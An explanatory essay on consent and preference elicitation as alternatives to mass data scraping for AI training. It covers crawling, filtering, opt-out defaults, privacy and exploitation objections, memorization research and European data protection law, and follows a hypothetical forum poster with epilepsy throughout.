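# Consent and preference elicitation as alternatives to mass data collection for AI training

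## What does mass data collection supply, and what could replace it?

AI companies train their models, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text, images and other records, much of it copied from the public web. The people who wrote the text or appear in the images have seldom had a say. Critics have proposed two kinds of alternative. Some want developers to get permission first, from individuals, from communities or through licences. Others want developers to ask people directly how an AI system should behave and train on the answers, instead of guessing, as they do now, from what people have written or clicked.

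These proposals concern different parts of the process, which a hypothetical example can show step by step. Ingrid has epilepsy. In 2019 she posted on a public forum about how she told her employer. In 2026 she asked a chatbot whether to worry about a new drug, and a few weeks later she filled in a survey on how chatbots should answer medical questions.

### From forum post to training text

Web scraping is the automated copying of content from websites, and crawlers are the programs that fetch the pages. A crawler downloads a page, collects the links on it and then downloads the pages they lead to. Ingrid's post could end up in a crawl without anyone submitting it. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a link from another site is enough.

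Common Crawl is a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give web-scale data to researchers who could not afford to run their own crawlers. Anyone can download its archive for free. The crawler prioritizes addresses near the densely linked core of the web and usually collects only a sample of each site's pages. Common Crawl (2026) reported that in June 2026 it reached 33.6 million registered domains and fetched 479 million addresses it had not fetched before. The November archive holds 2.2 billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this material.

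Large developers run their own crawlers too, and buy or license what they cannot crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, commercial licences, private datasets, users' chats, text that other models generated, and physical texts.

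Consent means agreeing to a particular use, knowingly and with the freedom to refuse. A patient consents to an operation, for example, when she signs the form after the surgeon has explained the risks. Ingrid gave no such consent. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on what people write in public discussion forums. For this, the company relies on legitimate interests, a ground in European and UK data protection law for using personal data (any information relating to an identifiable living person) without consent, subject to a three-part test.

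Unlike Ingrid, the forum's owner can turn crawlers away with a file named robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three well-known training collections and expressly declined to say whether a missing restriction implies consent. They also found that the largest sources in those collections more often host what users write, so one owner can decide for a great many posters.

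Most of what a crawler fetches never reaches a model. Commercial developers say little about how they choose their data, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data behind every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Removing spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and anything not in English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality. In one example from the paper, the lowest-scoring 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The classifier's examples of good writing included answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, so a clear post by Ingrid would have a fair chance of being kept.

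None of these steps depends on what the author wanted. The team took more care with academic PDFs and removed documents that tied medical or financial details to a named person. But it kept such documents if they were of a type "intended for public dissemination", and a forum post would presumably qualify.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more likely. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first, but after enough text it predicts "right", "around" or "back".

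Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in this way, 76.1% of them from web pages. Academic papers and computer code supplied most of the rest, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. If Ingrid's post ran to 200 tokens, it was about one part in thirty billion. The developer wouldn't notice its absence, so Ingrid gains no bargaining power by withdrawing it.

Developers can also train models on rewritten forum posts. Olmo 3's middle training stage used 100 billion further tokens, 5.9% of them from Reddit To Flashcards, a set of synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit discussions. The rewriting further separates a post from its writer, and nobody asks the writer for consent at this stage either.

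### Fine-tuning on judgements

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse bad requests. Fine-tuning, later training on much less data, turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this took about 45 billion tokens according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining text.

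Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate sample conversations. They then show it pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and train it to make the better answer more likely. For many systems, they also add a round of training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

Sometimes paid workers mark which answer is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes workers, hired through outside platforms, who select preferred answers and try to provoke bad ones. The company says this later training aims to produce behaviour that fits its constitution, a written list of principles it trains the model to follow. (Companies write most constitutions, though members of the public have helped to write some.) The workers know what they are doing and are paid for it, so here the developer does ask people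 for something. But it hires them to judge the answers in front of them, and nobody picked them to speak for Ingrid or anyone else who will use the chatbot.

Often no person makes the comparisons in preference data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) treats human and machine-made comparisons as substitutes and compares their costs. Olmo 3 relied heavily on machine-made comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one batch of 125,000 pairs that took the "better" answer from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model, so the ranking rests on the assumption that the larger model answers better. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model acted as judge. It is hard to say whose preferences such data reflects, although the method's name still includes the word "preference".

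### Training on conversations

Once a chatbot is released, its users supply new training material every day. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Those chats can include health information. King and colleagues point out that a conversation reveals more than an isolated fact would. For example, a user's question about her medication may also reveal her dose, her job and her fears.

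Under an opt-in default, a company uses a person's data only after they agree, just as a newsletter arrives only if the customer ticks the box. An opt-out default lets the company use the data until the person objects, just as a gym membership renews unless the member cancels. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless that person opts out, but does not train on a business's data unless the business opts in.

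Actual policies do not always fit the definitions of opt-in and opt-out. OpenAI warns in *Data controls in ChatGPT* that if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had opted in. Since autumn 2025, its consumer users have had to choose a training setting before they can continue, and the company keeps chats for five years if they allow training and 30 days if they do not. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), but King and colleagues class it as opt-out.

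Developers may also be tempted to infer what people want from how they behave in chats. A revealed preference is one inferred from behaviour. For example, a café owner who sees a customer order cake every Friday concludes that she likes cake. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and the same customer may say that she wishes the café sold fruit. If Ingrid keeps chatting after a soothing answer about her drug, a developer may infer that soothing answers are good. If asked, she might have said that she wanted to be told to ring her neurologist.

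### The two jobs of data

Mass-collected data gives a model knowledge and skills, such as English grammar, the side effects of drugs and how to write a working program. It also shapes behaviour and values, including whether the model speaks bluntly to a frightened person, what it refuses to do and how it handles moral questions on which its users disagree.

Asking people what they want can do a good part of the work of shaping a model's behaviour. Ingrid can say in one sentence that a chatbot should send people to a doctor before they change a dose, and a developer can train on that sentence as a rule or use it to judge answers. But her sentences can't teach a model English or pharmacology, if only because that takes too much text. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a person typing 40 words a minute in a full-time job would need some 900,000 years to produce as much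 text as Olmo 3 processed in pretraining. A model also has to learn what a dose is before it can apply her rule.

For knowledge and skill, then, the substitute for text taken without asking is text used with permission. Some of it is openly licensed, meaning its owners let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Publishers sell access to some, and people can donate their own writing. These sources change the terms on which developers get data, but developers still need a great deal of it.

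The division is not a clean one. *Alignment Pretraining*, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026)

 argues that what pretraining text says about AI systems affects how a model trained on it behaves. Traffic runs the other way as well, because fine-tuning sets are full of mathematics and programming exercises that add skill. A developer could run an excellent survey on behaviour and still end up with a model that has picked up habits from the crawl.

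### What would reach Ingrid

The survey Ingrid fills in is a form of elicitation, which means asking people for their preferences, values or rules. Aggregation is the rule for turning many answers into one decision. Friends choosing a restaurant, for example, may end up at different places depending on whether the majority decides or anyone can veto. Community-defined values are norms for data use or AI behaviour that a particular community sets for itself, much as the members of a shared garden might ban pesticides on their plots.

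Her forum post is the hardest of the three events to address. Her survey answers don't affect it, and an opt-in rule would require the developer to trace someone who wrote under a nickname seven years ago, and to leave the post out if she never replied. The forum's owner could have blocked crawlers in 2019, but a block added now affects only later visits, and Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as immutable once written. The members could also decide together whether to allow training on their discussions. This would be collective consent, a decision made by or for a group rather than person by person, and Ingrid might be outvoted.

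Consent is easier to get for the chats, because the company has Ingrid's account and can ask her on screen. It already runs an opt-in system for businesses. Elicitation could help here too. A developer that wants to know how people with epilepsy would like a chatbot to talk about drugs can ask them instead of using Ingrid's conversation. But real conversations contain problems that no survey designer thought to include, and people do not always know in advance what they will want at two in the morning after a seizure.

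The survey is the only place where anyone asks Ingrid what she wants from an AI. How much her answer counts depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose most respondents prefer quick reassurance, but most people with epilepsy prefer a referral. A simple majority produces a chatbot that reassures, while a rule that requires agreement across groups may produce neither behavior. Her answer also has no effect unless the developer trains on the result. Even a company that adopted all her suggestions could still train on her post from 2019.

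## What is wrong with taking personal data without asking?

It isn't obvious how a company wrongs Ingrid by training on her 2019 post without asking her. The post was public, she still has it, and she will probably never find out. Critics say the company breaches her privacy, exposes her to harm, profits from her unpaid work, and builds a system that affects her without giving her a say. Some add that scraped text is poor evidence of what she or anyone else values. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the rest, and asking permission would address some much better than others.

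### Privacy in public

Companies that scrape personal data usually defend the practice by saying the data was already public. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog answer that "public" has at least three meanings. It can describe how widely people know something, such as that Taylor Swift has finished a tour. It can be an official label, as when a state opens its records. Or it can mean "not private", in which case the defence is circular.

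Any stranger could have found Ingrid's post, but few were likely to. Solove and Hartzog call this kind of protection obscurity. People take out the trash in their pyjamas because they are unlikely to be seen, and they would behave differently if a camera recorded the street. Crawlers can also reach personal data that people never made public themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examines a large scraped dataset, warns that accessible data can include records that somebody posted after a breach.

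The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that gathering or passing on information is wrong when it violates the norms of the setting the information came from. The "Privacy" chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of a patient who doesn't mind her doctor sharing her records with another doctor but would object if her doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are equally secret in both cases, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ.

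The argument against training on forum posts is that information stays subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, that training breaks those norms, and that breaking them wrongs the person unless there is a good enough reason. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) sets out how to test such a claim. The first step is to identify the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the norms that govern its transfer, and to compare this flow of information with what is normal in that setting. Ingrid told fellow patients about her health and her job, presumably so that they could use the information in their own lives. A company that copies her post to build a product changes both the recipient and the terms of the transfer, so the flow is suspect.

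The second step is to ask whether the suspect flow still serves wider moral and political values, or the purposes of the original setting. The company can make a good case that it does, because a chatbot that has learned from epilepsy forums may help far more people with epilepsy than the forums did. Ingrid could reply that the forum's purpose was mutual support among people who knew the condition, which a chatbot does not provide. The theory doesn't settle who is right. Diamantis expects that courts using it would tend to side with companies, which have more money and more practice at arguing such cases. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but the company's argument in Ingrid's case was easy to make.

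Defenders of scraping also compare it to reading. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is automated browsing, which records what a human visitor could record by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that scale makes scraping a different act, since nobody could assemble billions of photographs by hand. They cite a US Supreme Court decision that recognized a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled criminal histories, even though anyone could find the individual records by searching enough courthouses.

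The objection to taking personal data without asking is strong against a company that compiles files on people. It is less convincing against pretraining, where a person's post slightly adjusts a model's word predictions and nobody looks that person up. Someone who reads a thousand forum posts and comes away with better English has done something similar, and few would say they had invaded anyone's privacy. The comparison fails if the model can later repeat personal details from its training data to millions of strangers, and whether it can is a factual question.

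Consent would not fully answer the privacy objection. Nissenbaum thinks it is the wrong test, since a doctor may properly consult a colleague without asking the patient. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argues that clearer consent notices cannot replace rules about what websites may collect and share. People also write about each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Alice, who texts two friends about her divorce. The friends then discuss it between themselves, so deleting everything Alice wrote would not remove her divorce from the data. Ingrid's post likewise describes how her manager reacted, and she can't consent on her manager's behalf.

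Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors explicitly meant for fully public use. This would protect Alice but limit what models can learn. Castro (2026), writing for a think tank that favours open scraping, argues in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that models limited to licensed sources such as news archives and journals would struggle with informal language, regional dialects and niche topics. Ingrid's forum is an example of the text they would miss.

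Solove and Hartzog oppose a ban on scraping. Search engines, archives and journalists who investigate large platforms all depend on it, and a ban would favour companies that already hold their own users' data over smaller rivals. *The AI data scraping challenge*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists research on opioid deaths as another use. But Solove and Hartzog also don't want to rely on consent, because websites could get users to click "accept" and then sell everything those users wrote. They would allow mass scraping of personal data only where it serves the public interest, with safeguards against harm. They admit that people will disagree about what the public interest is, so someone would still have to decide.

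### Harm to the people in the data

According to the argument from harm, it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk that they have not agreed to and that others could have avoided, and training on personal data does this. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of privacy, but its weak point is the claim that the risk is serious.

Most research has looked at memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages from its training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of models whose training data is open to inspection. They found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in that data, gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, and checked whether it reproduced the item exactly. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the items, including almost 20%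 of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model reproduced 2.7% of the items.

However, a correct answer does not prove that the model memorized it. Given a person's full name, a model can guess an address of the form firstname.lastname@gmail.com even if that address was not in its training data. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each answer the prompt already revealed. Across 32 languages, the models they tested recovered almost nothing once the researchers excluded prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer. Many of the phone numbers that a model did reproduce followed a fax number in the prompt that differed by a digit or two.

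*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used a much less revealing prompt, a blank email header with no name to copy. The researchers sent it to the model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times, and the model produced on average 374 different addresses that appear in emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which were in its training data. Company addresses follow patterns, so the model may have guessed a few of these, but it seems unlikely that it guessed most of them. Models therefore do memorize personal details, though earlier tests probably overstated how much.

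All of these models are small and old by current standards. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check what a current model has memorized in the same way. The best guide to what would happen at larger scale is an experiment. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same text, except that one of each pair also saw inserted material, including made-up biographies, between one and 256 times. Three things mattered:

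- **Repetition.** With 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of it could get the missing detail from the larger model almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.
- **The size of the collection.** The same number of copies left a weaker trace in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion.
- **Timing.** The model forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

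This partly supports the defence that one person's contribution is tiny. Ingrid's post might appear between one and seven times in a collection like Olmo 3's, which is about 59 times as large as the smaller collection in the experiment. A model would probably not reproduce the post, although larger models memorize more easily and copies on other sites would make it more likely. But Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. This would protect each person a little better, but it could mean taking data from more people, which is what critics object to in the first place.

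Memorization may not be the main danger. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Far fewer dealt with what a model can infer about people or piece together from scattered sources. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often use such details to verify users who have forgotten their passwords.

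The threat to Ingrid's nickname is more serious. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details and asked AI agents to identify them. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most, so the success rate for someone like Ingrid is probably lower.

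The agents in that study searched the live web, so Ingrid would be exposed to them even if every developer had left her post out of its training data. A right to refuse training would not help her here. Castro argues that governments should regulate harmful outputs, such as the disclosure of personal information that isn't public, and leave training data alone. He has a point about this kind of harm. Solove and Hartzog answer that the best time to step in is often when someone collects the data, because its later uses are much harder to control.

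Facial recognition shows why it matters when consent is required. Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images without asking and built a search tool that police forces around the world adopted. Each photograph in its database makes a particular person findable, so requiring consent to include them would have prevented most of the harm, but it would also have eliminated most of the product. Requiring consent only for training would have achieved less, because a company could train a face-matching model entirely on paid volunteers and the police could still use it to search a database of people who never agreed to be included.

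*The AI data scraping challenge* describes models that copy artists' styles and people's likenesses, and sexually explicit fakes of Taylor Swift. An illustrator who keeps her work out of the training data makes her style harder to copy. But someone who wants to make a fake of a neighbour can often upload a photograph of her, whether or not she was in the training data, so rules on how models are used matter more for the neighbour than rules on data collection.

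### Unpaid work

Ingrid could feel exploited even if she suffered no harm. She would object that a company makes money from what she and millions of others wrote and gives her nothing, though people who help to produce something valuable deserve a fair share of the proceeds. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues made a version of this case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argued that companies treat data as a by-product that users leave behind, and should instead treat it as work and pay for it.

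The obvious difficulty is that one person would earn very little. If a developer divided a billion dollars equally among the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining, Ingrid would earn about three cents for her 200 tokens, less than the cost of processing the payment. The developer could also argue that she did not write the post for money, and that a neurologist who learned something from it would owe her nothing.

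These replies work against Ingrid alone but not against everyone in her position. If all the writers withdrew their text, there would be no model, so the total can be worth a lot even if each contribution is tiny. Similarly, a company that underpaid every customer by three cents would still owe a lot of money. This suggests that the claim belongs to groups rather than individuals, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accordingly proposed unions that would bargain over data for their members.

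Another reply is that the public already gets its share through free chatbots, better translation and faster research. These benefits are real, and Ingrid uses a chatbot herself. But she would get the same service if she had never written anything, while the owners keep the profits. Whether that is fair depends on one's view of profiting from shared resources in general, and philosophers disagree about that outside AI too.

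In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the mass collection of data a new form of colonialism. They argue that companies now treat human life the way colonial powers treated land and labour, as a resource that is free to take, and that the gains again go mainly to a few powerful centres. They don't claim that the new form is as violent as the old one.

The comparison is weakest on what the victims lose. A farmer driven off his land can no longer grow food on it, but Ingrid still has her post, and the forum still works. She loses control over how the post is used and a possible share of the returns. The comparison is more useful on consent. Couldry and Mejias recall the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous people in a language they did not understand, demanding that they submit. They see terms of service as a modern counterpart,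 so on their view a formal act of agreement can be part of the taking.

Consent alone won't cure exploitation, whether or not one accepts the colonial comparison. People agree to bad bargains when the alternatives are worse. Mireshghallah and Li note that users who can't afford a business contract get weaker protection for their chats, and that people in developing countries may depend on free chatbots for services such as translation. Such a user may understand that the company will train on her conversations and still agree because she needs the translation. Payment or collective bargaining would address her complaint more directly than another consent screen.

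### Included in the data, absent from the decisions

Some critics care more about who decides what to build with personal data than about what companies take. They argue that people should have some say over systems that significantly affect them, and that being in the training data gives them none. Ingrid's words help train a chatbot that may one day advise her doctor or screen her job application, but she has no influence over how it treats people with epilepsy.

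In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguished contributing work to AI systems from having a part in decisions about them. AI systems already depend on large numbers of people who label images, solve puzzles that prove they're human, and post text online, but none of this work gives them a part in decisions. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues made the related point in *Power to the People?* (2022) that developers can invite people to take part only because it improves the product, without giving up any power over it.

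According to Solove and Hartzog, most lawsuits over scraping are between companies and concern property and contracts. The people whose data is scraped rarely take part. They also do not write the terms of service or robots.txt files of the forums where they post.

A defender can answer that the public doesn't vote on the design of cars or encyclopedias. People who dislike a product can buy another, and governments can ban the dangerous ones. This is a fair answer for a chatbot that people choose to use, but a poor one for a system that their employer or insurer chooses for them, because they can't switch.

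But her claim to a say has little to do with her forum post. If the system screens her cousin's job application too, the cousin has the same claim, even if he has never written anything online. So permission to use data neither creates the claim nor satisfies it. Even if every forum member sold their posts under a generous licence, the company would still decide alone whether its chatbot should reassure people or send them to a doctor. Asking people how the system should behave addresses this objection much more directly, provided their answers can change what the company does. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people mainly to look good.

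### Poor evidence of what people value

The last objection applies even if taking the data wronged nobody. A developer who wants a model to reflect human values needs evidence of those values, and scraped data is weak evidence for two reasons.

Data taken without asking represents some people more than others. A person who posts every day contributes far more text than someone who only reads, and people tend to write about an illness when it is going badly. Filters for language and quality, like Olmo 3's, narrow the selection further, and could remove a wise but clumsily written post and keep a polished advertisement.

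The other reason is that much of what people write or do isn't a statement of their values. They joke, sell things, repeat rumours and lose their tempers. Chat logs have the same problem. Ingrid may keep chatting after a soothing answer but still wish the chatbot had sent her to her neurologist.

Scraped text has some advantages here. It includes court judgments, sermons and long arguments about right and wrong, which people wrote with more care than they usually give to a survey. It also records what people worry about when no researcher has chosen the topic. The open web covers a wider range of people than Castro's news archives and journals would, so replacing it with licensed text could make the first problem worse.

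Asking permission would do little to solve either problem. People who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and even if everyone agreed, some posts would still be jokes that don't show what the writer believes. But the objection applies only to using data to shape a model's behaviour, since a model can learn grammar even from a sarcastic post.

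## When does the law require consent for AI training?

European data protection law often lets companies train AI on personal data without consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, offers six grounds for using personal data, and a company needs only one. Consent is the best known. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, saving someone's life, an official task, and legitimate interests. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same six grounds. Many people believe that the law requires consent. For example, Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, a guide to Meta's privacy settings, incorrectly writes that the GDPR "requires explicit consent to use personal data".

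Regulators doubt that consent could work for scraped data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains why in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*. The developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and they could not have foreseen this use when they posted. People must also be able to withdraw consent, which could mean retraining the model at great cost. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reached much the same view in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It added that the lack of a robots.txt file on a website does not amount to consent on anyone's behalf.

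Oddly, the law's high standard for consent leads developers to use a ground that requires no permission. Those who scrape data can't meet the standard, so they rely on legitimate interests instead. How well the law protects Ingrid then depends on how strictly regulators and courts apply the legitimate interests test.

### The test applied to a public forum

Suppose a developer's crawler collects text from thousands of public forums, including the one where Ingrid posted under a nickname in 2019. The GDPR can still cover her post, because data counts as personal if someone could identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use. Lermen and colleagues showed that AI agents can identify some forum users, so it is harder for the developer to argue that her nickname keeps her anonymous.

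The developer must then name a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts building a conversational assistant as an example, as it did in its earlier, more general Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. If the developer doesn't yet know what its model will be for, the EDPB recommends that it at least state whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific. Almost any serious developer can meet this requirement. However, the ICO warns that developers should provide evidence of the benefits they promise, because an innovative product is not necessarily beneficial.

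Necessity is harder to show. The developer must establish that the data will serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. In January 2024 the ICO thought that most generative AI training probably needed data on the scale that scraping supplies. It asked for views and heard from 77 organisations and 16 members of the public. Developers said they could not train these models without scraping, while publishers and artists said developers could buy licences instead. The ICO concluded that the question was not settled and now expects developers who scrape to explain why they can't use a different source.

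This gives the alternatives to scraping some legal force. Each capable model trained on licensed or donated text makes it harder for the next developer to argue that scraping is necessary. An alternative has to work equally well, though, and developers can cite Castro's complaint that licensed news and journals lack informal language. But a developer who wanted the informal language of epilepsy patients would have to explain why it could not ask a patients' organisation to collect some from volunteers.

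A developer that needs scraped data must still take only what it needs, a principle called data minimisation. According to the EDPB, this principle does not forbid training on very large collections, but the developer has to decide before the crawl what to leave out, such as bank transactions, location data and sites that mainly children use. After the crawl, it should filter out items with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers.

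The EDPB also tells developers to exclude websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and the file has no legal force of its own. But if regulators follow the EDPB, a developer that ignores the file will find it harder to defend using any personal data from the site.

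Another recommendation is to replace personal data with synthetic data where feasible. But somebody usually has to collect real text first, such as the Reddit discussions that Olmo 3's synthetic questions were based on. Synthetic text can keep Ingrid's name and dose out of the final training set, but developers still need a legal ground to copy her post. The ICO considers it an open question how far developers can rely on synthetic data for large amounts of training text.

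Finally, the developer has to weigh its interest against Ingrid's interest in controlling what she wrote. The EDPB also recognizes a wider harm, that people may censor themselves if they think an AI system could identify them from anonymous posts. Much depends on what Ingrid could reasonably expect. In one EDPB example, a freely accessible platform doesn't ban scraping and warns its users that it may happen, so they can expect developers to take their data. In another, the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training, so its users can't be said to expect it.

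Ingrid's forum was open to everyone and had no block, but nobody warned her, and in 2019 few people had heard of language models. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. This favours the developer, though less for a post from 2019 than for one written today.

Ingrid can't easily object to something she doesn't know about. The ICO warns that developers who leave people unaware will struggle to pass the balancing test, and says many developers fail to meet even basic transparency duties. The developer does not have to write to her, though. In an EDPB example that resembles her case, a developer collects up to 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers, and a clear public notice on its website is enough. But a developer that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 named people should tell each of them.

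A developer can improve its chances of passing the balancing test by adding safeguards the law does not already require, such as a list where people can register objections before the crawl begins. In an example from the EDPB, a developer that would generally pass uses only freely accessible text that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright opt-outs, lists its sources, and takes steps to stop the model from repeating personal data. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra protection against misuse, would fail.

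A careful developer would therefore probably not need anyone's consent to use posts from an ordinary hobby forum. A developer that fails the test risks a fine, and the EDPB said in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators could also order a company to erase an unlawfully collected dataset or, in some cases, the model itself.

### How settled this is

The EDPB adopted a consultation version of the guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so details could still change.

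The law may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it includes a new GDPR article that would let developers use personal data to build and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies already do this, but lawyers dispute whether it is legal, and the article would settle the dispute in the companies' favour. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation". The amendments are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

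### Health data

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive information like that in Ingrid's post, including information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and they also need one of the six ordinary grounds. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

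The developer could plausibly argue that Ingrid made her epilepsy public by writing about it where anyone could read it. The same argument is not plausible for everyone in the forum's archive. If a mother described her son's seizures there, he did not make his health data public himself.

Developers also rely on a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every page for sensitive data in advance. The court held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can sometimes help an AI developer that collects sensitive data by accident. The developer must filter such data out before and after the crawl, delete it when people ask, and test whether users can extract it from the model.

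A developer would struggle to claim that it collected the contents of an epilepsy forum by accident. It could not make that claim at all if it chose the forum for its medical content. It would have a better case if it collected the forum along with billions of other pages, but the EDPB would ask why its filters let through a site with "epilepsy" in the title. A cautious developer would leave the forum out, and its model might then have less information about living with epilepsy.

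*Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the law firm blog Privacy World, credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that a trained model can't easily unlearn it, but objects that the requirements in its guidelines do not always take account of this. The Digital Omnibus could ease the problem. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the proposals would create an explicit legal basis for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite strong safeguards.

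### A platform's own users

European law does not always require a company to get consent before training AI on its own users' data, even though the company can contact those users, which removes the main practical objection to consent.

GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* recounts that in 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) made Meta pause its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The DPC supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Meta revised the plan and announced that training would start in May 2025. A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training.

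The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests because it planned to use only posts that adults had made public, had told users in advance, and let them object or make their posts private. The proceedings were urgent, so the court's assessment was provisional and does not bind other European courts. The ruling also depends on Meta's ability to notify its account holders, whereas a developer that crawled Ingrid's forum has no way to reach her.

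Conversations with chatbots are different because they are private. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear action by the user, and the Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. A training setting that is on by default therefore can't count as consent, and the company needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests. Users then have a right to object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. So the opt-out switches in European users' settings are partly a legal requirement.

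The company could not rely on legitimate interests alone to train on Ingrid's question about her new drug, because the question is health data and she has not made it public. Explicit consent looks like the only realistic exception on the GDPR's list. The law comes closer to requiring her consent for training on this chat than on anything else she has written. The company may not notice that the chat contains health data, because it would have to detect which of its many conversations mention an illness. The ICO's view is that a company's intentions make no difference to whether data is sensitive.

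Regulators have recently become stricter about training on private messages. Some AI agents can read a user's email or direct messages to carry out tasks. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on data extracted in this way. The regulator told them that such training seriously intrudes on private life and does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

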